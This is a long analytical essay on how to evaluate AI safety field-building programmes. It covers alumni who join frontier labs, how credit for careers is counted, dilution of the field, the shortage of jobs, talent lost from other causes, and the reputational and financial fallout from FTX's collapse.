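The fellowship with 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose 30 of the 80 work at labs, and each of them improves the lab's reputation enough to bring k extra capabilities researchers into the industry. With harm ratio h, and assuming again that the fellowship changed all 90 careers, the total is

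80 − h × (10 + 30k).

If k is 1, the total falls from about 79 to 75 at a harm ratio of 0.12, which hardly matters, but from 70 to 40 at a harm ratio of 1. Nobody has measured k, but it's probably well below 1, because one junior safety researcher changes a large lab's reputation very little and some of the recruits will only have moved from another lab.

Staff can also withdraw the credibility they lend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, including Hubinger, who wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. According to Antonin, Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers called for regulation. So lawmakers do listen to insiders who warn publicly, but Coxon's case doesn't show whether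 they also worry less when a lab employs many safety researchers.

### The argument about working inside

Habryka's rough test is to look at the incentives in the places where a project sends people. By this test, a fellowship that fills labs' safety teams looks bad even if all its alumni do excellent safety research. Another comment in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* made the same point more bluntly, calling it a plus if recent recruitment efforts produced few new lab employees.

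In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that the labs' safety work still isn't slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's argument that it must win the race because only it will act morally. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since the letter also invites readers to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

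*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve a lab's odds of success much, even if that person resists the lab's incentives, and that a contract may stop them from taking an important discovery elsewhere. The first point isn't a reason to prefer a nonprofit, because one more researcher there is unlikely to change the odds much either. The contractual restriction is a real difference between working at a lab and working at a nonprofit.

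Joe Carlsmith had answered many of these objections a year before Bengio's letter, when moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that the company probably does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't. It can set an example in testing for danger, share evidence of danger that others will believe, and support regulation. Carlsmith adds that a person can do good at an employer that does harm overall, so a judgment about Anthropic's overall effect doesn't settle whether to work there.

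Carlsmith defends working at Anthropic even though he thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He says no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. Holden Karnofsky, who also went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, is more doubtful that dropping out would help. He expects that rivals who don't believe in the risks would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win.

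Carlsmith concedes several costs:

- Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which encourages groupthink and makes people less willing to criticise it.
- Employees can't write entirely freely. Carlsmith needs the company's approval for writing about work done there, though not for other writing.
- Salaries, shares and colleagues' opinions can change what a person believes.
- Outsiders may read the decision to join as a stronger endorsement than it is.

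Carlsmith wrote the essay partly to prevent that last misunderstanding, and it probably works for people who read it. But a recruit who sees only that another well-known safety thinker has joined Anthropic won't learn about his reservations.

Benton's reason for leaving Anthropic was nearly the opposite of Carlsmith's reason for joining. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton proposes outside inspection. Until that exists, though, the same secrecy is a reason to want some worried people inside labs, because they may be the only ones who can raise the alarm. Benton and Coxon were persuasive largely because they had worked there.

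### Whether insiders change decisions

The case for working inside labs depends on safety staff changing what the labs do. One documented example comes from the fellowship, where Anthropic says a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of ASL-3, the protections Anthropic uses for models that might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

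This method directly influenced a product and probably made it safer. But good safeguards also make a powerful model easier to release. Supporters can cite the method as proof that insiders matter, and Bengio could cite it as safety work that helps ship the next model. To choose between these interpretations, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have held the model back without the method.

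A decision to delay or cancel a model would be stronger evidence. In November 2026 Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most capable internal models (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones, but a debate falls short of a changed decision. And if a lab did keep its best models to itself, outsiders would know less about them, which is what worries Benton.

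Labs could settle some of this by publishing a list of launches and training runs that they changed after safety staff objected. To be credible, the list would also have to include the objections they overruled.

### How evaluators count lab jobs

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team mostly treats safety jobs at labs as successes. Of the nine people whose testimonials Bergal published, one works at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and lab employees also responded to the team's career survey. But Bergal thinks that many new hires at large safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or joining field-building projects. Bergal bases this view on where people would be most useful, without counting a lab's improved reputation as a harm.

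Douglas thinks this reflects a wider preference for working with labs over putting public pressure on them. According to Douglas, nearly all of Coefficient Giving's spending on AI governance takes the cooperative approach, and it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has a rule against safety-washing, but no large funder seems to have published a limit on how many of a programme's alumni may go to labs. Career advisers tend to judge the job rather than the employer. In July 2024 a critic asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. The head of its job board replied that it had already narrowed those listings to roles directly in safety and information security, after news stories about OpenAI a month earlier. The head added that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the organisation, and that a role could be a chance to do good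 work even at a company with a bad mission. Carlsmith makes the same argument, which leaves out what the hire does for the company's image.

### Funders with shares in the labs

Some funders of field-building own stakes in the labs. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI. More such donors are coming. Anthropic's *Announcements* records that its share sale began on November 10, 2026. The company listed later that month, which gave employees who plan to donate their shares a market price for them. Douglas expects these employees and the OpenAI Foundation to favour cooperation with the labs even more strongly in their funding.

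The conflict of interest is weak for an ordinary training grant. A fellowship that supplies ten researchers to a company with thousands of staff won't noticeably change its share price. The conflict is much stronger when a funder considers work that could restrain the labs. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in a lab's shares, and a campaign for strict regulation has a 1% chance of halving their value. Funding the campaign would cost the foundation an expected $5 million in share value, on top of the grant.

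Donors who mean to give everything away still have this problem. If Anthropic's shares fall, they won't be poorer themselves, but they will have less to spend on causes they believe in, and they may sincerely think this makes the world worse. Their grantees also depend on the share price, so a fellowship that relies on these donors has a reason not to publish embarrassing figures about what its alumni do at Anthropic.

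Selling the shares would remove most of the conflict of interest, and the public listing makes selling easier once any restrictions on early sales have ended. A funder might reasonably keep them, because lab shares should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when a safety funder would most need the money. But a funder who does so should disclose roughly how much it holds and let people without a stake decide on grants that could hurt the labs.

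Evaluators can have similar interests on a smaller scale. Carlsmith owned shares in public companies that benefit from AI before joining Anthropic, and points out that such investments can also distort judgement, though less directly. Carlsmith's precaution is to be able to afford both leaving Anthropic and losing the value of its shares. Coxon went further and resigned two months before receiving any shares.

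## Community growth, dilution and the shortage of places

A programme that brings 100 people into AI safety also changes the field for the people already in it. The newcomers' arrival is worth more than their own research if they start organisations and train others, and less if they mostly compete for the same few jobs and mentors.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal calls the case for persuading an equally talented friend to do safety work the multiplier effect, because success almost doubles the recruiter's own impact. Suppose persuasion takes a fraction t of the recruiter's career, raises the friend's chance of a safety career by p, and the friend's career would do q times as much good as the recruiter's. Recruiting is then better than working when

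p × q > t.

Six months is 2.5% of a 20-year career. Raising an equally able friend's chance of having such a career by 5 percentage points would therefore do twice as much good as six months of direct work.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* names two premises, one about how good the recruiter's own work would have been and the other about how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. The argument also depends on the field having room for the friend. If the friend takes a job that a nearly equal candidate would have filled, q shrinks to the difference between the two people.

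The multiplier also applies to careers that do harm. One commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) had helped with recruiting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The commenter said their most obvious effect was on a person with little interest in AI safety who decided to work on it, then took a capabilities job at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that a single conversation can redirect a career and that recruiters have little control over where it goes.

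Bergal's main evidence that persuasion works is the 2023 survey, in which the most common influences after university groups were 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). The share of respondents who named something the team was funding, 60%, is probably too high because of how the team found them. The answers also mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. Only six people named MATS, and five named the online course that became BlueDot. The survey is therefore much better evidence for the student groups of that period than for the fellowships and courses that have grown since.

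### Counting one career several times

The survey's table of common influences contains 426 mentions by 329 people, not counting sub-entries. If every programme and author listed took full credit for the career of each person who named them, together they would claim more careers than there were respondents.

For example, in one of Bergal's testimonials, Adam Kaufman, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that the community around Harvard's student group was probably necessary for him to take AI safety seriously as a career. He said that a conversation with Redwood's chief executive at a retreat and a Redwood internship through MATS were each probably decisive in getting him the job. The organisers of the student group, the retreat and MATS could each truthfully count him as one extra safety researcher.

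Suppose one person goes through a student group, a retreat and a fellowship, then takes a safety job. The table compares two ways of dividing the credit.

| What the career depended on | Credit if divided equally | Marginal contribution of the group, retreat and fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| All three programmes | ⅓ each | 1, 1, 1 |
| Any one of the three | ⅓ each | 0, 0, 0 |
| The fellowship alone | ⅓ each | 0, 0, 1 |

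If evaluators divide credit for a career equally among the programmes involved, the shares always add up to one career, but programmes that made no difference also get credit. A programme's marginal contribution is what would be lost if it closed while the others carried on. That is the right measure for a decision about one programme, but evaluators can't add together the marginal contributions of several programmes.

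Suppose each programme spends $10,000 on this person and a funder values a safety career at $20,000. If the career depended on all three programmes, each one evaluated alone appears to produce $20,000 of value for $10,000, but together they cost $30,000. If any one would have been enough, each appears to add nothing, and a funder who closed all three would lose a career that $10,000 could have secured.

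Coefficient Giving pays for student groups, retreats and fellowships, so it needs to evaluate the whole route as well as each programme along it.

A programme can claim many more careers than it caused. According to a secondary summary, *Field Building Analysis*, 37% of 342 BlueDot alumni (about 127 people) were working full-time on AI safety, but BlueDot estimated that only 20 of them, about a sixth, would not have been doing so without the course.

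### The 2022 memo

Money for AI safety was plentiful in early 2022, partly because of Bankman-Fried's company FTX. Open Philanthropy's field-building team wanted to enlarge the talent pool and hoped to sharply increase its grants, according to its *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*.

Kidd blames "an influential memo from 2022" for turning people against "mass movement building" on the grounds that it would dilute the field's quality, but the essay's text doesn't give the memo's author or title. The closest match is Habryka's *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (2022), written for a private conference and published that May. Kidd may have meant a different memo, because Habryka's never uses the phrase "mass movement building" and covers money and trust as much as quality.

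Habryka feared that the community would attract newcomers faster than it could pass on its culture. The community's money would also attract people who wanted a share and would study how to please those in charge. Habryka had asked academics in competitive fields how much of their labs' lunchtime conversation was about impressing committees and securing positions, and the median answer was around half. The danger was a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so the sellers of good products leave. Habryka concluded, "very tentatively", that growth on this scale wasn't worth it.

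FTX collapsed that November, and the doubts spread. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, someone who had spent almost a decade building infrastructure for the community said they were much less interested in "pouring gas into this existing engine". A movement-builder unsure what to do next wrote *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, partly to learn which kinds of movement-building the critics opposed.

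MATS answered three criticisms in May 2023, including one about capabilities work. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* responded to the shortage of jobs by noting that three alumni had started teams or organisations that could hire others. It also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if their work became more relevant to safety or they gained skills for a later safety job. Counting them this way is reasonable for any one person, but it makes an oversupply of researchers hard to detect.

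Another criticism was that fellows would defer to their mentors and lower the field's standard of reasoning. MATS required each fellow to write a plan explaining what danger their project addressed and how it would help, and told fellows to "download but don't defer" when learning a mentor's views. MATS gave no evidence on whether fellows became more independent. *ideas for improving epistemics in ai safety outreach* raises a related worry that some participants come to believe AI risk matters without understanding why or hearing strong counterarguments.

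By 2025 Kidd thought this caution had held the field back. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers slowed the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, and that training programmes arrived late, while the frontier labs doubled or tripled in size each year. Kidd admits that the essay contains "a lot of hot takes" and that field-builders have an interest in its conclusion.

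The effect of caution is hard to separate from that of FTX's collapse, which would have slowed growth anyway. Kidd also told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and very few got jobs. Recruiting faster would have left more people disappointed unless organisations had grown too.

Kidd (2023) had offered a better explanation in a May memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, arguing that the field was short of people who could lead research and that Redwood had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. The memo recommends many small organisations, because one that outgrows its managers "dilutes" its vision. So Kidd accepted that dilution could damage an organisation, but doubted that it would damage the field.

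### Whether newcomers lower the standard

If a community grows by a factor of g in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers end up as 1 − 1/g of its members. That is a fifth if the community grows by 25% and two-thirds if it triples. A commenter on Habryka's memo suggested that newcomers learn more slowly when there are more of them per existing member. If so, above some rate of growth, members' average knowledge falls and may not recover.

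Another commenter asked why the average should matter more than the total. Suppose a field of 1,000 people adds 500 who are half as productive. Average productivity falls by a sixth, but total output rises by a quarter. The newcomers would have to make everyone else 25% less productive to cancel that gain. This could happen if senior people had to spend more than a day a week selecting and supervising them, but that is a demanding condition.

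Kidd's answer to dilution is to keep standards high for grants and selective programmes. Habryka objected that people who feel unfairly denied resources may turn against the field's ways of judging talent. Some will learn to fake the signals that selectors look for, and in the worst case they will organise to make the field's judgement worse so that they can get in. Habryka compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

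Kidd replied that MATS had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards. A third participant noted that investment banks and trading firms cope with many ambitious applicants, but that AI safety gets worse feedback on whether its people are doing useful work. Faked signals seem a more likely problem than organised hostility, since every applicant has a reason to look good and few have time for a campaign. Nobody in the exchange had data on what rejected applicants do next.

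Habryka and Kidd disagreed about whether MATS fellows had got better or worse. Kidd reported that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had improved. Habryka thought the median fellow had clearly got worse and that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, which Kidd said was wrong. The falling acceptance rate fits both accounts, because it would also fall if more people applied for the wrong reasons.

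Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes guessed that participant quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth had more very weak participants. The disagreement is partly about what quality means, since Kidd's measures mostly track skill at machine-learning research, while Habryka cares more about understanding the problem.

The same attendee suggested testing people on basic alignment questions without internet access. If MATS gave similar questions to every cohort, it could find out with little effort whether this kind of understanding was declining.

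### More fellows than jobs

The figure of 2,000 research fellows in 2026 is the low end of two organisations' estimate of 2,000 to 2,500, across about 20 fellowships. Demand for places is much higher. MATS alone had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made one offer for every 17. If the average applicant spent three hours applying, that round took more than three years of full-time work, almost all of it by people who didn't get in.

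According to Kidd's essay, applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year in 2025, while the number of researchers in the field was growing 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be about three times as many applicants per researcher as at the start.

At 25% annual growth, a field of 1,000 people creates 250 jobs a year, and a field of 3,000 creates 750. With 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year, there are roughly three to ten fellows for each new job. The true ratio is probably lower, because some people do several fellowships, others go back to a degree, and jobs also open up when existing staff leave. Coefficient Giving's much larger budget may also be creating jobs faster than in 2025.

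In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about why organisations weren't hiring more of the juniors entering the field. The main reason was a lack of senior people to supervise them. Organisations with money to hire still turned down promising candidates because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. They looked instead for people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits held them back.

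Since a bad hire wastes scarce supervision, employers relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong reference from someone they trusted. Fellowships can supply both, which helps their alumni compete for jobs but doesn't create more supervisors. Interviewees suggested standard evaluations by mentors and four-week work trials, which would help employers choose better people for existing posts but wouldn't create more supervisors either.

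AI may make the shortage worse. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more routine work. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed badly designed code that the juniors accepted. MATS describes these findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it has an interest in what they imply about fellowships. But a shortage of supervisors is an inconvenient finding for a programme that trains juniors, which makes it more believable.

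The value of training one more junior researcher depends on what limits hiring. If the limit is a shortage of supervisors, another good candidate mostly takes a place that someone similar would have filled, and a grant that helps an experienced researcher to lead a team could be worth more than several fellowship places. The new leader may also create jobs for other programmes' alumni, a benefit that an evaluation would miss if it counted only the leader's own career.

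Outside research, the shortage is of qualified candidates rather than places. The two organisations that estimated the number of fellows report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy for other work, such as running programmes or operations, may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. Both organisations were launching a programme to train people for such work, so they had a reason to stress the problem. If they are right, moving a fellow from research training to programme management would fill a post that might otherwise stay empty, but it would not add to the number of safety researchers.

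## Talent drawn from other causes and from academia

People who move into AI safety stop doing something else. What the rest of the world loses is the good they would have done there, less whatever a replacement does in their place. If s is the safety work a recruit adds in a year, a is the good the same person would otherwise have done, and r is the good the replacement does in the old post, the net gain is

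s − (a − r).

The replacement has to come from somewhere too, so r should exclude any good that person would have done anyway.

### Three recruits

Suppose a fellowship recruits a public-health specialist with ten years' experience, a doctoral student in machine learning and a trader. Each then does one unit of safety work a year that nobody else would have done.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* gives a rough guide to how much of a hire's value a replacement supplies. At a meeting of effective altruist leaders, 25 attendees estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second-choice applicant instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. For a senior post the averages were about $455,000 and $1.45 million, which implies that the second choice supplies 69% of what the first would. For a junior post the share was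 67%. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, and answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Losing someone who already knows the job probably does an organization more harm than hiring its second choice.

The example assumes a figure of two-thirds for the specialist. The student leaves halfway through a doctorate, and the supervisor finds a replacement who does half of the research that would have been lost. The trading firm easily replaces the trader, but the trader had planned to give most of the salary to charity, and the replacement keeps it.

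| Recruit | Share a replacement supplies | Net gain if the forgone work is worth a tenth of the safety work | Net gain if it is worth the same | Net gain if it is worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health specialist | Two-thirds | 0.97 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Doctoral student | Half | 0.95 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Trader who donates | None | 0.9 | 0 | −3 |

Recruiting the specialist does harm only if her old work was worth more than three times as much as the safety work, whereas recruiting the trader does harm if the lost donations were worth more than the safety work. The least is lost by recruiting a trader who would have kept the money, because the world gives up almost nothing.

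In a testimonial for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Neel Nanda, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recalls nearly accepting a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of safety internships. To work out what was lost by that choice, an evaluator would need to know how much Nanda would have donated as a trader, and to whom.

If the doctorate would have led the student to a pretraining team, *a* would be negative and the net gain slightly larger.

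### A reader's question

In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's post, a reader asked whether Bergal factored in the opportunity cost of people doing things other than AI safety research. The reader couldn't see why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless, or working in public health, should give up work they were good at.

Bergal didn't answer. Someone else replied that AI safety also needs policy researchers, managers, recruiters and operations staff, so experienced people don't need to start again as junior researchers. They added that Kairos, which runs a remote mentorship programme and supports student groups, had tried to word its decision emails so that applicants better suited to other work would consider that work. The respondent also mentioned two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, and called the situation an emergency for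 which "a lot of people should" drop what they are doing.

The two doctors are evidence that s can be high for people from public health. We can't infer anything about a from them, because nobody in the exchange said what they had been doing before or who does that work now. The argument from emergency amounts to a claim that s is so much larger than a that a hardly matters. That may be right, but nobody estimated how much larger s is.

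Bergal's testimonials include one from Ryan Kidd, whose interests moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI. MATS probably gained a great deal from this, but the post doesn't discuss what the other two causes lost.

### What MATS fellows gave up

MATS has asked its fellows what they would otherwise have been doing. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 24% of that winter's fellows would most likely have done alignment research on their own and 13% with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

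So more than a third would have been doing safety research anyway. Recruiting them took little talent from other work, but it also added less to safety. One respondent would probably have sought a research engineering job at an AI lab, though this "may not have been realistic". None of the published answers mentions global health, animal welfare or any other charitable cause. But the question covered only one winter, and a fellow who took a few months off from a software job may never go back.

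In the 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked whether the programme had made any of their career outcomes worse. Many said no. Among those who described a cost:

- A doctoral student said that leaving for a while to do unrelated work had slightly affected relations with their supervisor.
- A machine-learning engineer would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.
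- Someone who was likely to go into technical research because of MATS was less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better.
- Another had a slightly negative experience overall, felt out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved.

These losses seem modest, but MATS published a selection of answers without saying how many people gave each kind. It also asked alumni only about their own careers. The supervisor might have described the absence differently, and the engineer's old employer might have had trouble filling the post.

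Some fellows spread interest in AI safety when they returned to their universities. One alumnus got more people there interested in alignment, and their adviser was due to teach a safety course the following semester.

### Global health, animals and biosecurity

Nobody seems to have counted how many people other causes have lost to AI safety. Surveys of effective altruists show which causes they think are important, which is only loosely related to where they work. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that AI had caught up with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. Of about 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. Animal welfare had also risen. On average, respondents would still give about three-fifths of the movement's resources to near-term work for people and animals.

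Even a large change in these ratings wouldn't prove that anyone had switched. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, which analyzes an earlier round, points out that without following the same people over time, we can't tell whether members have changed their minds or new members have different priorities.

Many people have the impression that AI safety is drawing talent from other causes. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) observes that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. That could affect a malaria charity more than a few resignations would, because students who would once have heard about global health and AI at the same club may now hear only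 about AI. The charity would have no way to identify the applicants it missed.

The clearest deliberate shift came in July 2026, when 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager thinks AI could plausibly transform the world within five years, and that experienced people would achieve much more by working on that. The board still lists junior jobs in these areas, partly in the hope that the people who take them will build skills and later move to AI. Health charities that hire through the board may therefore train junior staff who then leave for AI work.

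The immediate loss to these charities may be small. Among people who used the board after it first shifted towards AI in 2025, roughly 88% clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. 80,000 Hours also links to three other job boards that cover the jobs it dropped, and has coordinated with them.

A departure hurts a cause less when the cause can easily replace the person who left. Lauren Mee, who started an organisation to recruit people into animal advocacy, now thinks that nonprofit work for farmed animals may be approaching saturation (*Lauren Mee's quick takes*). If so, another applicant could do much of the work of someone who left.

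Biosecurity looks more vulnerable, since *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* calls people its primary constraint. In *Ajeya's quick takes* (October 2025), Ajeya Cotra argued that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. Cotra put existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, largely deferring to a colleague on the second figure. At the midpoints, the risk from AI is about 12 times as large, so switching does more good only if one more person would cut biological risk by at least 12 times the percentage by which they would cut AI risk. Cotra favours switching because biosecurity is much more neglected and has a lot of straightforward work to do, such as stockpiling protective equipment. On this view, a programme that turns a biosecurity generalist into an AI policy generalist probably does harm.

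AI safety field-builders also send people to biosecurity. BlueDot has relaunched a biosecurity course, and Pivotal, which runs one of the nine fellowships in Clay's dataset, has started a biodefence fellowship.

### Universities

Safety fellowships probably harm universities less than AI companies have by hiring away many of their researchers. When a professor leaves for a company, the university also loses the students that professor would have taught. Fellowships mostly take students and recent graduates, for a few months, and some of them return to university. One MATS alumnus went back to a doctorate at Imperial College London and tried to build it around an idea from the programme.

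The comparison fits better when a fellowship leads to a job. Another alumnus planned to pause a doctorate "for the foreseeable future" to join Anthropic. If that person would have become a professor, their university loses a future teacher. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia. As a result, AI safety also has fewer academic posts to draw people back.

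Some grants add people to universities. In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger's new group at Cambridge up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing power. Krueger already had a faculty post, so the grant added places for students in his group. The wider lab had only about two graphics processors per student. The fund arranged to get back up to $120,000 if the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported Krueger, so its net cost could have been as low as $80,000.

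In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report, Adam Gleave explained the decision to fund a safety-focused lab. He estimated that its graduates would each save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their ideas. He thought the largest benefit might be indirect, since the lab could recruit students from outside effective altruism and change how senior academics thought about safety. He considered these indirect effects among the more uncertain benefits, and thought short-term impact alone barely justified the grant.

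Gleave also saw risks, mainly that the unrestricted money might support a student the fund would not have chosen. Supervisors might also become plentiful, which would make the lab less influential than expected. The write-up treats the research students would have done elsewhere only as a problem for the grant to solve, because many students interested in safety ended up in labs that worked on unrelated topics. It doesn't discuss whether any of that research was valuable.

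The same report suggests that grants for individual doctorates have little effect on other fields. Gleave expected that such grants had mostly helped people start a doctorate sooner, without changing their long-term careers. If so, the grants also do little for AI safety.

### Who counts the loss

No evaluator of a field-building grant seems to have published an estimate of *a*. The Center for AI Safety's models give research unrelated to safety a value of zero. Rethink Priorities reports that the leaders it surveyed valued one typical junior hire joining the effective altruism community at about $2 million on average. It suggests that a project recruiting one such person a year might warrant a budget of that size. That figure does not subtract the value of the person's previous work. If the recruit came from an animal charity already in the community, the community would gain only the difference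 in value between the two careers.

Even critics of the field's rapid growth have mostly overlooked the loss of talent from other causes. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* lists three complaints about rapid growth, and none of them is about harm to other causes.

Evaluators count forgone work when it is safety research. MATS asked its mentors what they would give up to take on an extra fellow, and 95% said it would take time from their own projects. Rocket and colleagues cite the research that mentors give up as a reason to be strict about admissions. Nobody seems to have asked the fellows' former colleagues how losing them affected their work.

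The funders' mandates seem to explain most of this pattern. Bergal's team exists to increase the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes. By that standard, a move from biosecurity to AI is both a loss and a gain, while a move from malaria to AI is only a gain. Coefficient Giving as a whole also funds global health and farm animal welfare. It could pay one charity to train a malaria researcher and another to recruit that researcher into AI safety, and its capacity-building team would have no reason to record the loss. It is reasonable to judge a team's performance by its mandate, but a grant can fulfill that mandate without doing good overall.

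80,000 Hours argues on impartial grounds that work on AI is now worth far more than the alternatives. Its manager considered the objections that other causes are more tractable and that some people are better suited to them, but still judged AI the better use of experienced people. The manager conceded that this could be wrong.

If safety work is worth ten times the public-health specialist's old work, and a replacement supplies two-thirds of what she did, ignoring the loss to public health overstates the net gain by only about 3%. But that assumes she succeeds in safety work. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of AI Safety Camp's participants become new safety researchers. If her chance is 5% and she has to resign to find out whether she will succeed, the expected gain is 0.05 times the value of successful safety work and the expected loss is 0.033 times that value, so the loss cancels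 two-thirds of the gain. A part-time course that lets her find out before she resigns would avoid most of the loss.

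## Reputational damage that spreads between projects

A scandal at one project can make other projects lose money, staff and access to policymakers, even if they did nothing wrong. AI safety projects are exposed to this because many share the same few funders, offices and advisers. Outsiders often don't distinguish between them, and treat anyone who worries about AI catastrophe as part of effective altruism.

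The damage can spread in several ways. When a donor goes bankrupt, its creditors may want grantees to return the money. A newspaper may mention a disgraced person in a story about somebody else's programme. People may avoid a name or venue they associate with trouble. A funder who takes the blame for one grantee may stop supporting others that look similar.

### What FTX gave and what its lawyers reclaimed

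FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its grant-making arm, the Future Fund, was nine months old. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. All but about $30 million of this was FTX's investment in Anthropic.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of FTX's bankruptcy. ABI (2023), a bankruptcy institute, summarises a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the money FTX had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. Nobody seems to have published a total for the AI safety grants that FTX left unpaid.

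Lawyers for the bankrupt company then tried to recover money for its creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. According to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, the lawyers asked a Delaware court in October 2023 for permission to subpoena the Center's records, alleging that it had not responded to requests to account for the money voluntarily. Their filing also mentioned a phone call and emails between the two sides. Bankman-Fried was on trial for fraud around then, so news items such as Nover's, in *Hard Numbers*, mentioned the Center alongside the trial.

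The *FTX Examiner Report* says that the lawyers collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits across all causes, an average of up to $1.4 million each, without going to court. The lawyers started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest weren't worth pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 still received letters asking for the money. In a discussion of *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, one recipient of a small grant said they gave all of it to other charities after the deadline for claims had passed.

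MATS took no money from FTX. Kidd told Haimes that it was one of the few field-building projects from 2022 to survive, but gave two other reasons for its survival. MATS had a proper policy for handling complaints and misconduct, and it chose mentors by consulting the same experts as Open Philanthropy. Consulting those experts made MATS attractive to its main funder, and probably more dependent on it.

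Unpaid and reclaimed grants would have hurt these projects even if nobody had thought less of AI safety. An evaluator should count this harm as a risk of relying on one donor, separately from any loss of reputation.

### What happened to trust

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 members of the effective altruism community who answered questions about FTX's collapse in December 2022. Their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. Of the respondents, 31% had lost substantial trust in the community's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles.

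People who prioritised long-term risks such as AI were less worried than those who favoured causes like global poverty. The survey probably missed people who had already left in disgust, though angry people may also have been more likely to respond. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey a year later, trust in the main organisations was slightly lower still, and 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "effective altruism" but still promoted its projects.

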